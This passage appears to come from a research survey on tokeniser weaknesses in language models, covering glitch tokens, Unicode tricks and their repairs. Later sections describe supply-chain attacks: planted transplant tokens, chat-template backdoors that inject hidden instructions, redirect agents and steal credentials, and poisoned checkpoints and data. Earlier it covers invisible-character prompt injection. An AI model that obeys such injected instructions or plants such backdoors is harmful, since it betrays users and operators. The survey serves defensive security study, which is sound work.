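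A tokeniser processes the numbers that encode characters, not their shapes on the screen. Replacing one letter of a common word with a look-alike can therefore turn a single familiar token into several rare ones. These tokens are the canonical tokenisation of the altered text, so the attacker needs no special access. Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 had no visible effect in any of them.

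In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues showed that a single hidden change to a text's encoding significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable language systems, and that three were enough to break most of them. The attacks worked on commercial services from Microsoft and Google as well as on open models.

Some specialised classifiers are still vulnerable. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 87% when look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, and to 59% at 20%, but more substitutions had no further effect. The paper suggests that look-alikes turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. Rare tokens are more likely here, because RoBERTa's tokeniser works on bytes and can represent any character. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026)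 checked whether altered messages would survive delivery to real phones. Messages with invisible characters or look-alikes arrived intact and looked the same as the originals on Android and iOS.

Large chat models handle look-alike characters better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models recognise many look-alikes and restore the original characters, but miss some that people can easily read.

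Models can sometimes be attacked through text that they can read but people can't. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid instructions in invisible characters within ordinary text and tested whether five models would follow them. Across 8,308 outputs, compliance rose sharply when models could use tools, with the largest effect equivalent to a rise from 0% to 40%. Telling a model how to decode the text raised compliance by up to 95 percentage points. Unlike the other failures, this one requires the model to decode the text, so thin training data coverage might even protect it.

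The same problems occur without an attacker. Arabic and Persian use versions of the letters kaf and yeh that look alike but have different Unicode code points. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) describes a collection of texts in Dari, the variety of Persian spoken in Afghanistan, in which this difference silently set six columns of labels to zero. One column recorded whether a person had mentioned school closures, and 442 people had.

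### What normalisation fixes and breaks

Developers can remove some of these differences by *normalisation*, which converts equivalent characters to one standard form before tokenisation. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode distinguishes canonical equivalence from a looser compatibility equivalence. The letter "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. These two encodings are canonically equivalent, and the form NFC turns both into the single character. NFKC also replaces compatibility characters, such as decorative or full-width letters, with plain ones. *SentencePiece* (2018), a widely used tokeniser program, applies NFKC by default.

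*TokSuite* provides the best evidence of how much this matters. It compares 14 language models with the same design and starting values, all trained on about 100 billion tokens from the same sources but with different tokenisers. When test questions used decorative Unicode characters, accuracy fell by an average of 53% in relative terms. The model with XGLM's tokeniser, which applies NFKC normalisation, lost only 11%, while every other model lost at least 51%. Normalisation is probably the reason, because although the tokenisers differ in other ways too, XGLM's had no such advantage with ordinary noise such as typing errors and look-alike characters. Larger models weren't much more robust. With one tokeniser, the average drop across all the tests was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion.

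Like the other common clean-up steps, NFKC has limits. A model that never receives decorative characters can't learn to produce them, and the conversion can destroy meaning, as when "x²" becomes "x2". NFKC also leaves Latin and Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged, because Unicode treats them as different letters.

| Step | What it fixes | What it misses or damages |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | Different encodings of one accented letter | Misses decorative letters, look-alikes and most invisible characters |
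| NFKC | Decorative and full-width letters as well | Loses superscripts and styling; misses look-alikes across alphabets |
| Replacing look-alikes | Mixed alphabets within a word | Can confuse letters that are distinct in another language |
| Removing invisible characters | Hidden text | Damages spelling in several scripts |
| Removing accents | Inconsistent use of accents | Merges different words |

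Consistent encoding is worthwhile even without an attacker. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, applied NFKC normalisation to a Hindi dataset that contained two encodings of the same letters. This took little effort and raised the accuracy of a grammar-analysis program slightly, from 87.09% to 87.38%. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) found that standardising the script reduced the number of tokens per word slightly but consistently across 17 languages.

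Removing characters is riskier. Gorman and Pinter give the example of Greek, where the position of an accent distinguishes the word for "law" from the word for "county". Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala need invisible characters called joiners and non-joiners, which control how neighbouring letters combine. These characters are missing from the vocabulary of the multilingual model mT5, presumably because excessive cleaning removed them from its training data. *Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System for Indic to Indic Languages* (2023) describes a system that covers Malayalam and Marathi but whose normaliser deletes both kinds of character, which can create the same gap in coverage.

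Persian shows how hard it is to find one rule for all text. According to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), the non-joiner is part of standard spelling, but informal writers often omit it. The Dari study found it in 38% of responses and recommends replacing it with a space, which turns one written word into two. *Institutional Books* (2026) avoids part of the problem by normalising heavily only for internal comparisons between passages, such as finding duplicates, and never storing the result. Its published text has had little normalisation beyond NFC. Even so, it removes zero-width spaces, which can mark word boundaries in Thai and Khmer, because scanning software inserts them inconsistently.

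A developer could use a similar separation for security, searching a heavily normalised copy of each input for hidden text while giving the model a version with its spelling intact. The filter would still need rules for each script, because Persian words ordinarily contain the zero-width non-joiner, which would be suspicious in an English word.

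## Audits of vocabularies for rarely trained tokens

Under-trained tokens cause problems even when text is encoded in the usual way, unlike retokenisation and look-alike characters, which disturb a model by giving it an unusual encoding of familiar text. Audits try to count the under-trained tokens in a vocabulary and determine how models respond to them.

### The first glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident. They clustered the 50,257 token embeddings of a GPT model and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member. Instead, the same few strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and what looked like code from online shops. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

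Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they passed to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 problem tokens, or 0.7% of the vocabulary. They classed 241 of these as merely confused. Most were parts of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website". The other 133 had stranger effects. ChatGPT stalled or produced an unrelated word, and the GPT-3 model sometimes replied with evasions or insults. By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT appeared to have been patched.

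Some of the tokens also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, a setting that should always produce the same output. This was probably not specific to glitch tokens, since one reader reported the same behaviour with ordinary prompts.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokeniser's corpus had contained raw web text that the developers later left out of the model's training data. Readers commenting on their post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, found a likely source for several of the usernames. The names belonged to leading members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards by posting one number at a time. Some had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. If the tokeniser's corpus included these threads, the names would have appeared often enough to become tokens, and later filtering out comments without real text would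 have removed nearly all examples of them from the training data.

Other tokens are rarely trained because later merges absorb them into longer tokens. BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, and " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" are numbers 42,089 and 42,090. This suggests that the shorter string rarely occurred outside the longer one. Similarly, the token " practition" occurs only 13 times in OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, because the tokeniser normally merges it into " practitioner" or " practitioners".

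### Finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights

A token's distance from the average embedding was an unreliable sign that it had rarely been trained. In GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, the strange tokens lay close to the average, but in the largest GPT-2 model they tended to lie as far from it as possible. One reader of the post pointed out that GPT-2 uses a single table for input and output, so training the model never to predict unused tokens also shapes their embeddings.

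Land and Bartolo based their detection method on this difference. First, they decode every vocabulary entry to text and encode the text again. Some entries don't reappear, because the tokeniser always splits their text in another way. Others are control tokens or incomplete pieces of a character. Land and Bartolo exclude all of these entries because they can't test them with an ordinary prompt.

Next, it ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they look. If the model has a separate input table, the indicator is the length of each token's row, since weight decay shrinks rows that training never updates. If the input and output share a table, the method starts from entries known to be unused, such as those that only pad the table to a convenient size. It averages their vectors into a reference vector $\bar u$ and calculates, for each token's vector $u_i$,

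$$c_i=1-\frac{u_i\cdot\bar u}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar u\rVert}$$

Training pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in much the same direction, so a value near zero marks a suspect.

Finally, Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompt the model to repeat each token. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% with every prompt. They usually confirm between 5% and 50% of the tokens they test, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. The 374 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found make up a share of the vocabulary within this range.

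The training data of OLMo v1.7 7B is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their indicators with how often each token occurred in it. The two were clearly related, which is good evidence that the method detects tokens that were rare in training and not just odd behaviour. However, the method requires the model's weights, and the 2% cut-off limits how many tokens it can find. A token that appeared a few hundred times in training might also pass the repetition test even if the model had learned little about its meaning.

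### Three tests instead of one

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published an audit of ten models based only on the models' behaviour. They asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests on it. The table shows how the number of glitch tokens grows as the tests are added.

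| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.15%) | 16,579 (12.93%) | 22,026 (17.17%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.84%) | 13,488 (10.52%) | 15,878 (12.38%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.80%) | 23,706 (9.55%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

The three-test definition gives a count 88% higher than repetition alone for the smaller Llama model and 74% higher for Qwen. But even repetition alone gives far higher rates than Land and Bartolo's method. One reason is that Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary, not just the most suspicious 2%. They also required an exact copy from a single prompt, so a model that turns "bsite" into "website" fails. Land and Bartolo clear a token if the model gives it a probability of at least 1% with any of their prompts.

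Many of the tokens that Tang and colleagues count may therefore have had plenty of training. Results from the two Llama models support this, since the models share a vocabulary and Meta trained them on much the same data. The larger model failed the repetition test on 14% fewer tokens than the smaller one. It also had 43% fewer additional failures on the spelling and length tests (5,829, compared with 10,293). If sparse coverage in the training data were the main cause of these additional failures, model size should have made less difference.

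Tang and colleagues argue that failures on the length test are mostly specific to the token, because more than 80% of each vocabulary passes. That pass rate rules out a general inability to count characters, but it doesn't show that the failing tokens are under-trained, because long tokens are harder to count however often the model has seen them. The paper's totals are best read as the number of tokens a model handles unreliably, probably only a minority of which are under-trained.

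### Why deleting merges fails

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token is an obvious repair, since the tokeniser then leaves the token's text in smaller, better-trained pieces. But when Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8 27B, the glitch rate rose in both models. The deletions repaired 36.82% of Llama's glitch tokens and 40.73% of Qwen's, but broke 9.73% and 6.48% of their normal tokens, which are far more numerous. In Llama, they repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300, raising the glitch rate from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen, the rate rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

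Deleting a merge can damage normal tokens that are built from the merged token. For example, deleting the merge for "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and Qwen then failed the tests on it. Deleting further merges, to break the text into smaller pieces, did more damage to normal tokens and didn't consistently repair more glitch tokens. Qwen's fix rate rose to 44.23% at the second level of splitting and fell to 38.61% at the third, while Llama's fell and then rose.

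### Choosing a replacement for each token

Tang and colleagues' own repair, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokeniser unchanged and replaces each known glitch token in its output with normal tokens that decode to the same bytes. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token because the glitch token "rastructure" appears only during merging, not in the final encoding. The repair depends on how well models handle non-canonical tokenisation.

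GlitchPatch searches for the replacements in advance. It treats each position between the bytes of a glitch token as a point and links two points wherever a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Every route from start to end is a possible replacement, including routes that BPE's merges would never produce. GlitchPatch does a quick ranking of the routes by how often their tokens, alone and in neighbouring pairs, fail a few test prompts. It then keeps up to eight routes and tests them more thoroughly.

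A replacement must first pass three check tests, one each for repetition, spelling and length. GlitchPatch then compares it with the original token on 12 further prompts. If the original passes $m_+$ of them, and the replacement fixes $N_{\text{fix}}$ failures, causes $N_{\text{reg}}$ new ones and adds $\Delta$ tokens, its score is

$$U=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

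Suppose the original token passes four prompts. A three-token replacement that fixes seven failures and breaks one success scores $0.583-0.5-0.005$, or about 0.08. Another of the same length that fixes six failures and breaks no successes scores about 0.50, so it ranks higher. The best replacement must score above 0.05 and then pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, which makes it harder for a replacement to be accepted by luck.

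This method repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models, with a range of 80.50% to 91.04%, and reduced the mean glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. Much of the success comes from choosing a replacement separately for each token. When Tang and colleagues replaced the same tokens by a fixed rule, such as undoing the last merge or splitting into single characters, no rule repaired more than 54%. About 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens can't be repaired by replacement because no sequence of normal tokens spells them.

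No normal token got worse when tested by itself. The design guarantees this, because the replacement table contains only glitch tokens and a normal token therefore reaches the model unchanged. The repair could still cause errors in longer texts that contain both kinds. Tang and colleagues asked 1,500 questions about the normal words around a repaired token, and the repair corrected six wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong.

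### Repairs that alter the model

The three rival methods all work inside the model. GlitchProber corrects the activity of certain neurons while the model runs. GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner trains a small set of extra weights that switches on for glitch tokens. The table gives averages over the ten models, except for broken tokens, where it gives the total out of about 1.58 million.

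| Method | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Preparation time | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | about 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

The rival methods also broke very few normal tokens, so the methods differ mainly in how many glitch tokens they repair and what access they need. A company that has tested and approved a fixed model can add GlitchPatch without changing the weights, though it has to rebuild the table after any fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and GlitchPatch picks replacements using differently worded versions of the same three kinds of task used to measure success. This probably favours GlitchPatch somewhat. GlitchPatch also came first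 on other tasks, but with a smaller lead over GlitchCleaner.

### Reports about newer models

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, and cite one source for each. The source for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum whose title describes an endless loop of repeated tokens. A loop alone isn't evidence of a glitch token, because language models can also get stuck repeating ordinary words.

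The Claude source is a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), about a prompt that promises more text and then breaks off. Instead of asking for the rest, the model often writes what a user might have sent next, as a base model would. One commenter saw this in about 70% of attempts, while another could not reproduce it in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the developer interface. *What Claude Saw Below* also attributes the behaviour to the unfinished prompt. The prompt consists of ordinary words and a common punctuation mark, and neither account identifies a rare vocabulary entry. Post-training data probably contains few messages that stop halfway, so thin coverage may still be involved, but of a message format rather than of vocabulary.

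The evidence for GPT-5 is much better, and comes from an analysis published in September 2025, soon after OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models. These models use the same vocabulary as GPT-5, so the investigator could look for odd tokens in the open embeddings and try them on the closed model. When asked to repeat the word for "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word for "people". The answer was wrong but related in meaning, so the model had evidently learned something about the token.

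Many of the odd tokens were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Unexpectedly, their embeddings were longer than average, whereas Land and Bartolo's indicator flags short ones. The investigator took the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked several models four times what each token meant. Of the 49 tokens listed in the results, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and failed every time on 19. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly.

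A correct translation is strong evidence that the token occurred in GPT-5's training data, because the token's number alone doesn't reveal its meaning. A wrong translation is weaker evidence that the token was absent, since the model might have seen it too few times to learn it. The analysis also found that tokens with more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448). Lists of blocked phrases on GitHub might be one source of these strings, but a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too.

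### What a vocabulary reveals about its corpus

The tokeniser file can reveal information about the data without any model. In October 2026, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, tested whether an attacker could tell from a vocabulary if a particular website was in the tokeniser's corpus. They start from a simplified picture of BPE in which a string becomes a token if it occurs at least $\theta$ times. If the corpus contains website $D$, the string $t$ enters the vocabulary when

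$$f_{\text{rest}}(t)+f_D(t)\ge\theta$$

where the two terms count its occurrences in the rest of the corpus and on the site.

Suppose a string must occur 1,000 times to become a token. A string that occurs 100,000 times elsewhere becomes a token whether or not the site is included, so finding it in the vocabulary doesn't show whether the site was used. If a string occurs 950 times elsewhere and 80 times on the site, it becomes a token only if the site is included. The best evidence therefore comes from strings that are rare elsewhere but frequent on the site, as the r/counting usernames were.

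The attacker doesn't know the true counts and has to estimate which tokens are rare. Jain and colleagues do this by training 8 to 20 tokenisers of their own on random halves of similar data. They encode the website's text with the target tokeniser and measure the share of the resulting tokens that appear in few or none of their own tokenisers' vocabularies. Some sites use unusual language, so the researchers compare this share with the one they get by encoding the same text with their tokenisers that weren't trained on the site.

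The benchmark has 4,133 websites from C4, half of them in the corpus. The table compares the new attack with Vocabulary Overlap, the strongest earlier one, which counts how many of a site's distinctive tokens are in the target vocabulary. The AUC is the chance that a random included site scores higher than a random excluded one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns give the share of included sites that each attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of excluded sites.

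| Vocabulary size | AUC, new attack | AUC, Vocabulary Overlap | Sites found, new attack | Sites found, Vocabulary Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.718 | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.771 | 36.8% | 34.6% |

The new attack ranks sites better than the other attack at every vocabulary size, but it is worse at finding sites when few false alarms are allowed, until the vocabulary reaches 170,000 entries. Both attacks improve as the vocabulary grows, because a larger vocabulary has room for rarer strings. Several of the models that Tang and colleagues audited have more than 200,000 entries.

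These figures would be less impressive if the developer had used few of the suspected sites. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the corpus, an attack matching the best result in the table would correctly identify about 37 and wrongly flag 99. The attacker also needs to know how the developer trained the tokeniser and to have similar data. Jain and colleagues tested only BPE and English websites. A commercial corpus could be so much larger that a single site would rarely push a string over the threshold.

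Removing rare tokens has little effect when the frequency threshold is low. With a vocabulary of 200,000, deleting every token that occurred fewer than 32 times left the AUC at 0.877 for an attack that had adapted its scoring to the defence, slightly above the 0.875 for the undefended tokeniser. A threshold of 64 lowered it to 0.768. Jain and colleagues lowered it to about 0.59 with a threshold of 256, but that removed roughly 115,000 tokens. They also tried deleting only the tokens most typical of the included sites. This reduced the original attack's AUC to 0.548, close to guessing, but an attacker who knew about the deletions could reach 0.694, because text from those sites now broke into more pieces than expected.

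A vocabulary is evidence about the tokeniser's corpus, which may differ from the model's training data. The username " SolidGoldMagikarp" shows that the tokeniser's corpus contained a certain Reddit forum, but the models' inability to repeat it suggests that their training data contained little or nothing from that forum. An investigator has to test the model to learn about its data, as in the GPT-5 analysis.

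### Evidence of harm

Models make more mistakes on realistic tasks because of these tokens. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and put them into questions about named things, sentences to copy and names in program code. The models answered 43.7% of the questions acceptably, copied 39.5% of the sentences exactly and used 52.6% of the code names correctly. With GlitchPatch, which changed only the encoding, the figures rose to 69.3%, 65.7% and 68.3%, so the original tokens must have caused many of the errors. One model, asked about "fortawesome", a name connected with an icon library, described a game about building forts.

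Errors like these could matter for security when a program acts on the output, for example when an agent must copy the name of a file or software package exactly. An attacker might choose a name that the model is likely to get wrong. Tang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur but didn't try to exploit them. Texts with glitch tokens are also fairly uncommon. Even under the broad three-test definition, only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one.

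The link with unsafe output is less certain. Tang and colleagues cite two earlier papers for it, one of them their own, and tested it by inserting glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. On average, the models responded unsafely to 23.4% of the requests, and to 6.1% after GlitchPatch had replaced the tokens it could. Since the text was the same, the encoding evidently affected the result. But they don't report a rate for the same requests without the inserted strings. If that rate was also around 6%, the glitch tokens nearly quadrupled the risk. If it was closer to 20%, they added little, and the repaired strings made the models more cautious than the plain requests would have.

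Of the two rival repairs, GlitchCleaner repaired more glitch tokens than GlitchEdit on all three models, yet it left 15.6% of responses unsafe, compared with 8.8% for GlitchEdit. The repetition, spelling and length tests therefore do not measure exactly what makes a token likely to produce an unsafe response. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because a language model classified the responses and matched human annotators on only 93 of 100. Its 7% error rate is larger than the 6.1% of responses it classified as unsafe after the repair.

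## Tests of tampered tokenisers and model packages

Developers of an open-weight model publish a package of files that anyone can download, run, alter and upload again. The glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found had entered the vocabulary by accident, but someone who alters a package can plant a token on purpose. They can instead change the weights or the small program that formats conversations. None of this requires influence over the original training data.

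### What is in a model package

| Part | What it determines | Can a person check it by reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model turns tokens into predictions | No, there are usually billions of numbers |
| Vocabulary | Which strings are tokens, and their numbers | In principle, but it often has over 100,000 entries |
| Merge rules | How a BPE tokeniser splits a text | In principle, but the list is about as long |
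| Chat template | How a conversation becomes one text, with markers for each speaker | Yes, though some run to hundreds of lines |
| Loading code (some packages only) | What the user's computer runs to start the model | Yes, for a programmer |

The chat template, a program that runs before every reply, is one of the easiest parts of a model package to read, but few users read it. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that people generally assume the template only handles formatting.

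Many people download a *quantised* copy of a model, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. GGUF, the usual format for these copies, packs the weights, tokeniser settings and chat template into one binary file. In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held over 1.8 million GGUF files. Developers usually release only the full-precision weights, and volunteers make the quantised copies. Users therefore have to trust a stranger as well as the developer, and they often treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

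Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file from malicious behaviour trained into the weights. Malware scanners can look for the code but can't recognise the behaviour, because the weights are only numbers.

### How a transplanted token changes its effect

A *tokeniser transplant* gives one model, the recipient, the vocabulary of another, the donor. Developers do this when they want to combine models from different families. The recipient has no embeddings for tokens that only the donor has, so the transplant tool builds them from the tokens that both models share. If shared token $j$ has the vector $a_j$ in the donor and $b_j$ in the recipient, the tool finds coefficients $\beta_j$ that reproduce the donor's row for the new token and applies them to the recipient's vectors:

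$$x_{\text{donor}}\approx\sum_j\beta_j a_j,\qquad x_{\text{recipient}}=\sum_j\beta_j b_j$$

This works if the shared tokens are arranged similarly in both models. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit differences between the two arrangements.

Suppose that two models share only two tokens. In the donor, their vectors are almost the same, $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$. In the recipient, they are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The attacker adds a token to the donor with the row $(0,-0.1)$, which is the donor's first vector minus its second. The tool therefore computes the coefficients $1$ and $-1$, and adds the row $(1,-1)$ to the recipient.

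A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and the model's internal state. If the donor's state is typically $(10,0)$, the new token scores 0 and the shared tokens score 10 each, so the donor produces the new token about once in 44,000 tokens. If the recipient's state is typically $(10,-10)$, the new token scores 20 and the shared tokens score 10 and $-10$, so the recipient produces the new token almost every time.

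In real models, which have far more dimensions, Liu and colleagues aim the new row at the recipient's average internal state, which they estimate by running the recipient on public text. They also keep the donor's row away from the directions in which the donor's states vary most. The attacker adds only one token and its row to the donor and trains neither model, but must know in advance which recipient and transplant method will be used. Clean data don't constrain the planted row, just as they didn't constrain the free weight in the two-dimensional backdoor example.

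### How often the planted token appears

Liu and colleagues tested all 20 donor–recipient pairings of five small models. They used 256 prompts from each of three sets (general instructions, questions about a passage and school mathematics) and measured the share of replies that contained the planted token. In ten pairs, the token appeared in at least 50% of the recipient's replies on one or more sets but in no more than 5% of the donor's replies on any set. Lowering the recipient's threshold to 20% added three more pairs. In the most extreme case, the token appeared in all of the recipient's replies to the mathematics prompts and none of the donor's.

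The method also worked with a single Gemma 2 donor and 13 recipients from five model families. For eight of the recipients, the token appeared in more than 99% of replies on average, but in no more than 3% of the donor's replies on any prompt set. Each recipient needed its own planted row, so a single file aimed at all 13 would need 13 extra tokens.

The table shows three pairs in more detail. The coherence scores come from an automatic evaluator and run from 0 to 1.

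| Recipient and donor | Replies with the token | Share of all output tokens | Coherence, clean transplant | Coherence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, Qwen2 0.5B | 100% | 100% | 0.778 | 0.624 |
| Ministral 3B, Qwen2 0.5B | 65.8% | 9.4% | 0.919 | 0.956 |
| Ministral 3B, Gemma 2 9B | 96.5% | 23.5% | 0.925 | 0.832 |

The coherence scores are a poor measure of readability, since SmolLM2 produced only the planted token and still scored 0.624. The attacker chooses the string that the token displays, which could be an insult that embarrasses the company running the model or an inconspicuous tag that marks the model's output.

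Tokeniser transplants can damage a model even without an attack, but the attack doesn't depend on that damage. In six pairs, a clean transplant lowered benchmark accuracy by no more than two points, yet the planted token appeared in at least 85% of the attacked model's replies on one or more prompt sets.

Light fine-tuning didn't reliably remove the token from the models' outputs. Liu and colleagues tuned two attacked models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They tuned each model on three datasets in turn and tested it on ten kinds of prompt. The token became rare mainly on prompts that resembled the tuning data. When the models continued encyclopaedia text, it still appeared in more than 87% of outputs, whichever dataset had been used. After tuning on school mathematics alone, it appeared in more than 70% of outputs on average for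 other kinds of prompt. Consistency training had a similar limitation, working poorly when the prompts lacked variety. Merging the attacked model's weights with a clean model's left the planted row intact.

The planted rows also passed Land and Bartolo's Magikarp scanner in all 20 pairs. A simple search for geometric outliers in the donor would have rejected many ordinary tokens along with the planted rows. Testing the donor is the wrong approach, because the harm appears only after the transplant. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers quarantine or test the new rows in the recipient before using it. In most of the successful attacks, the token needs no trigger, so it would be easy to find. Even if it appeared in only 3% of replies, 100 varied prompts would reveal it about 95% of the time. But the developer would have to search the output for newly added tokens, because a reader might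 overlook a small tag.

### Backdoors in chat templates

A chat template can carry a backdoor with a trigger. Fogel and colleagues modified templates to check whether the user's latest message contained a certain phrase. If it did, the template placed the attacker's instruction at the start of the prompt, ahead of the operator's *system prompt* (the standing instructions that models treat as having high authority). The change took fewer than ten lines.

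Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on four programs used to run them. With the trigger, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the instruction called for plausible wrong answers. When it called for a web address of the attacker's choice, the models included the address more than 80% of the time. They found no measurable loss on normal inputs, as expected, because without the trigger the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original.

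The tests also covered agents in 3,868 episodes from two benchmarks. The backdoor redirected the agents' use of tools and got past all of the benchmarks' defences against injected instructions. Such defences examine user input or tool output, but the template adds its instruction later. In further tests with two real agent programs, BrowserUse and OpenHands, the backdoor led to stolen credentials and malicious code in software.

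*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder design. Its template adds the same conditional instruction to every system prompt, so the model itself has to detect the trigger and act on it. The instruction is therefore also present in normal conversations, where it could affect the answers or be exposed if the model repeats its system prompt. In tests on six open and three closed models, using five text-classification datasets, attack success rates reached up to 100%. Single-word triggers were generally more effective than whole sentences, which are harder to spot. The results show that the closed models follow such an instruction, but people who use a closed model through its provider don't normally download a template for it.

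Hugging Face's automated scans missed the altered templates in both studies. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to identify malicious templates, but it caught only a small fraction. Fogel and colleagues explain that scanners look mainly for files that run harmful code when loaded. An earlier flaw let a template run arbitrary code on the user's machine, which developers can prevent by isolating the template program. Isolation doesn't stop the new backdoors because they use only standard template features.

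This attack works because models follow instructions well, a skill that post-training covers thoroughly, so it doesn't depend on thin training coverage. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better may be easier to exploit. Defenders could use the same mechanism by putting safety rules in the template, where user input can't reach them.

### Poisoned post-training data and checkpoints

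An attacker can also tamper with the weights, or with the data that someone else will use to tune them. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's account of such attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes tests of three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent through its training. The most direct is to add examples that pair a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action, for instance by contributing to an open dataset that developers trust. The second targets agents trained on recordings of another agent at work. Instructions hidden in a web page can make the recorded agent do something harmful, which then becomes a training example. The third is to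 start training from a base model that already contains the backdoor.

Tampering with a checkpoint doesn't always require training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the computing units of a network, was enough to put a backdoor with a short payload into a capable agent model. The technique is called Lazarus, and the agent executes the attacker's command when a specific trigger appears (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft also found that agents built on frontier models could identify the anomalous edits.

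Training a backdoor into an existing model is also cheap. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, July 2026) reported that a security researcher had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. The researcher was Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, which credits The Register, ten training examples were enough for a backdoor that allowed remote code execution.

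These reports are second-hand, but a first-hand account of a similar experiment makes the cost plausible. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person backdoored coding models on a single graphics processor, training each for between 14 minutes and a few hours. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the models included the malicious payload in every output.

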